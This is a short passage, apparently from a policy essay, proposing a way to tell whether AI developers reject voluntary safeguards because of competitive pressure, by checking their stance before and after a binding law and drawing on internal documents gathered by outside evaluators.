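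A quicker test is whether developers who resist a voluntary safeguard accept it once the law binds all their main rivals. If they do, competition was probably the obstacle. If they don't, they probably doubt that the safeguard works or object to its direct cost. Researchers would need to know what position each company held before the rule passed, ideally from internal documents, because a company has little reason to admit publicly that it rejected a useful safeguard to stay ahead. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could collect those documents and the testing records while the decisions are still being made.
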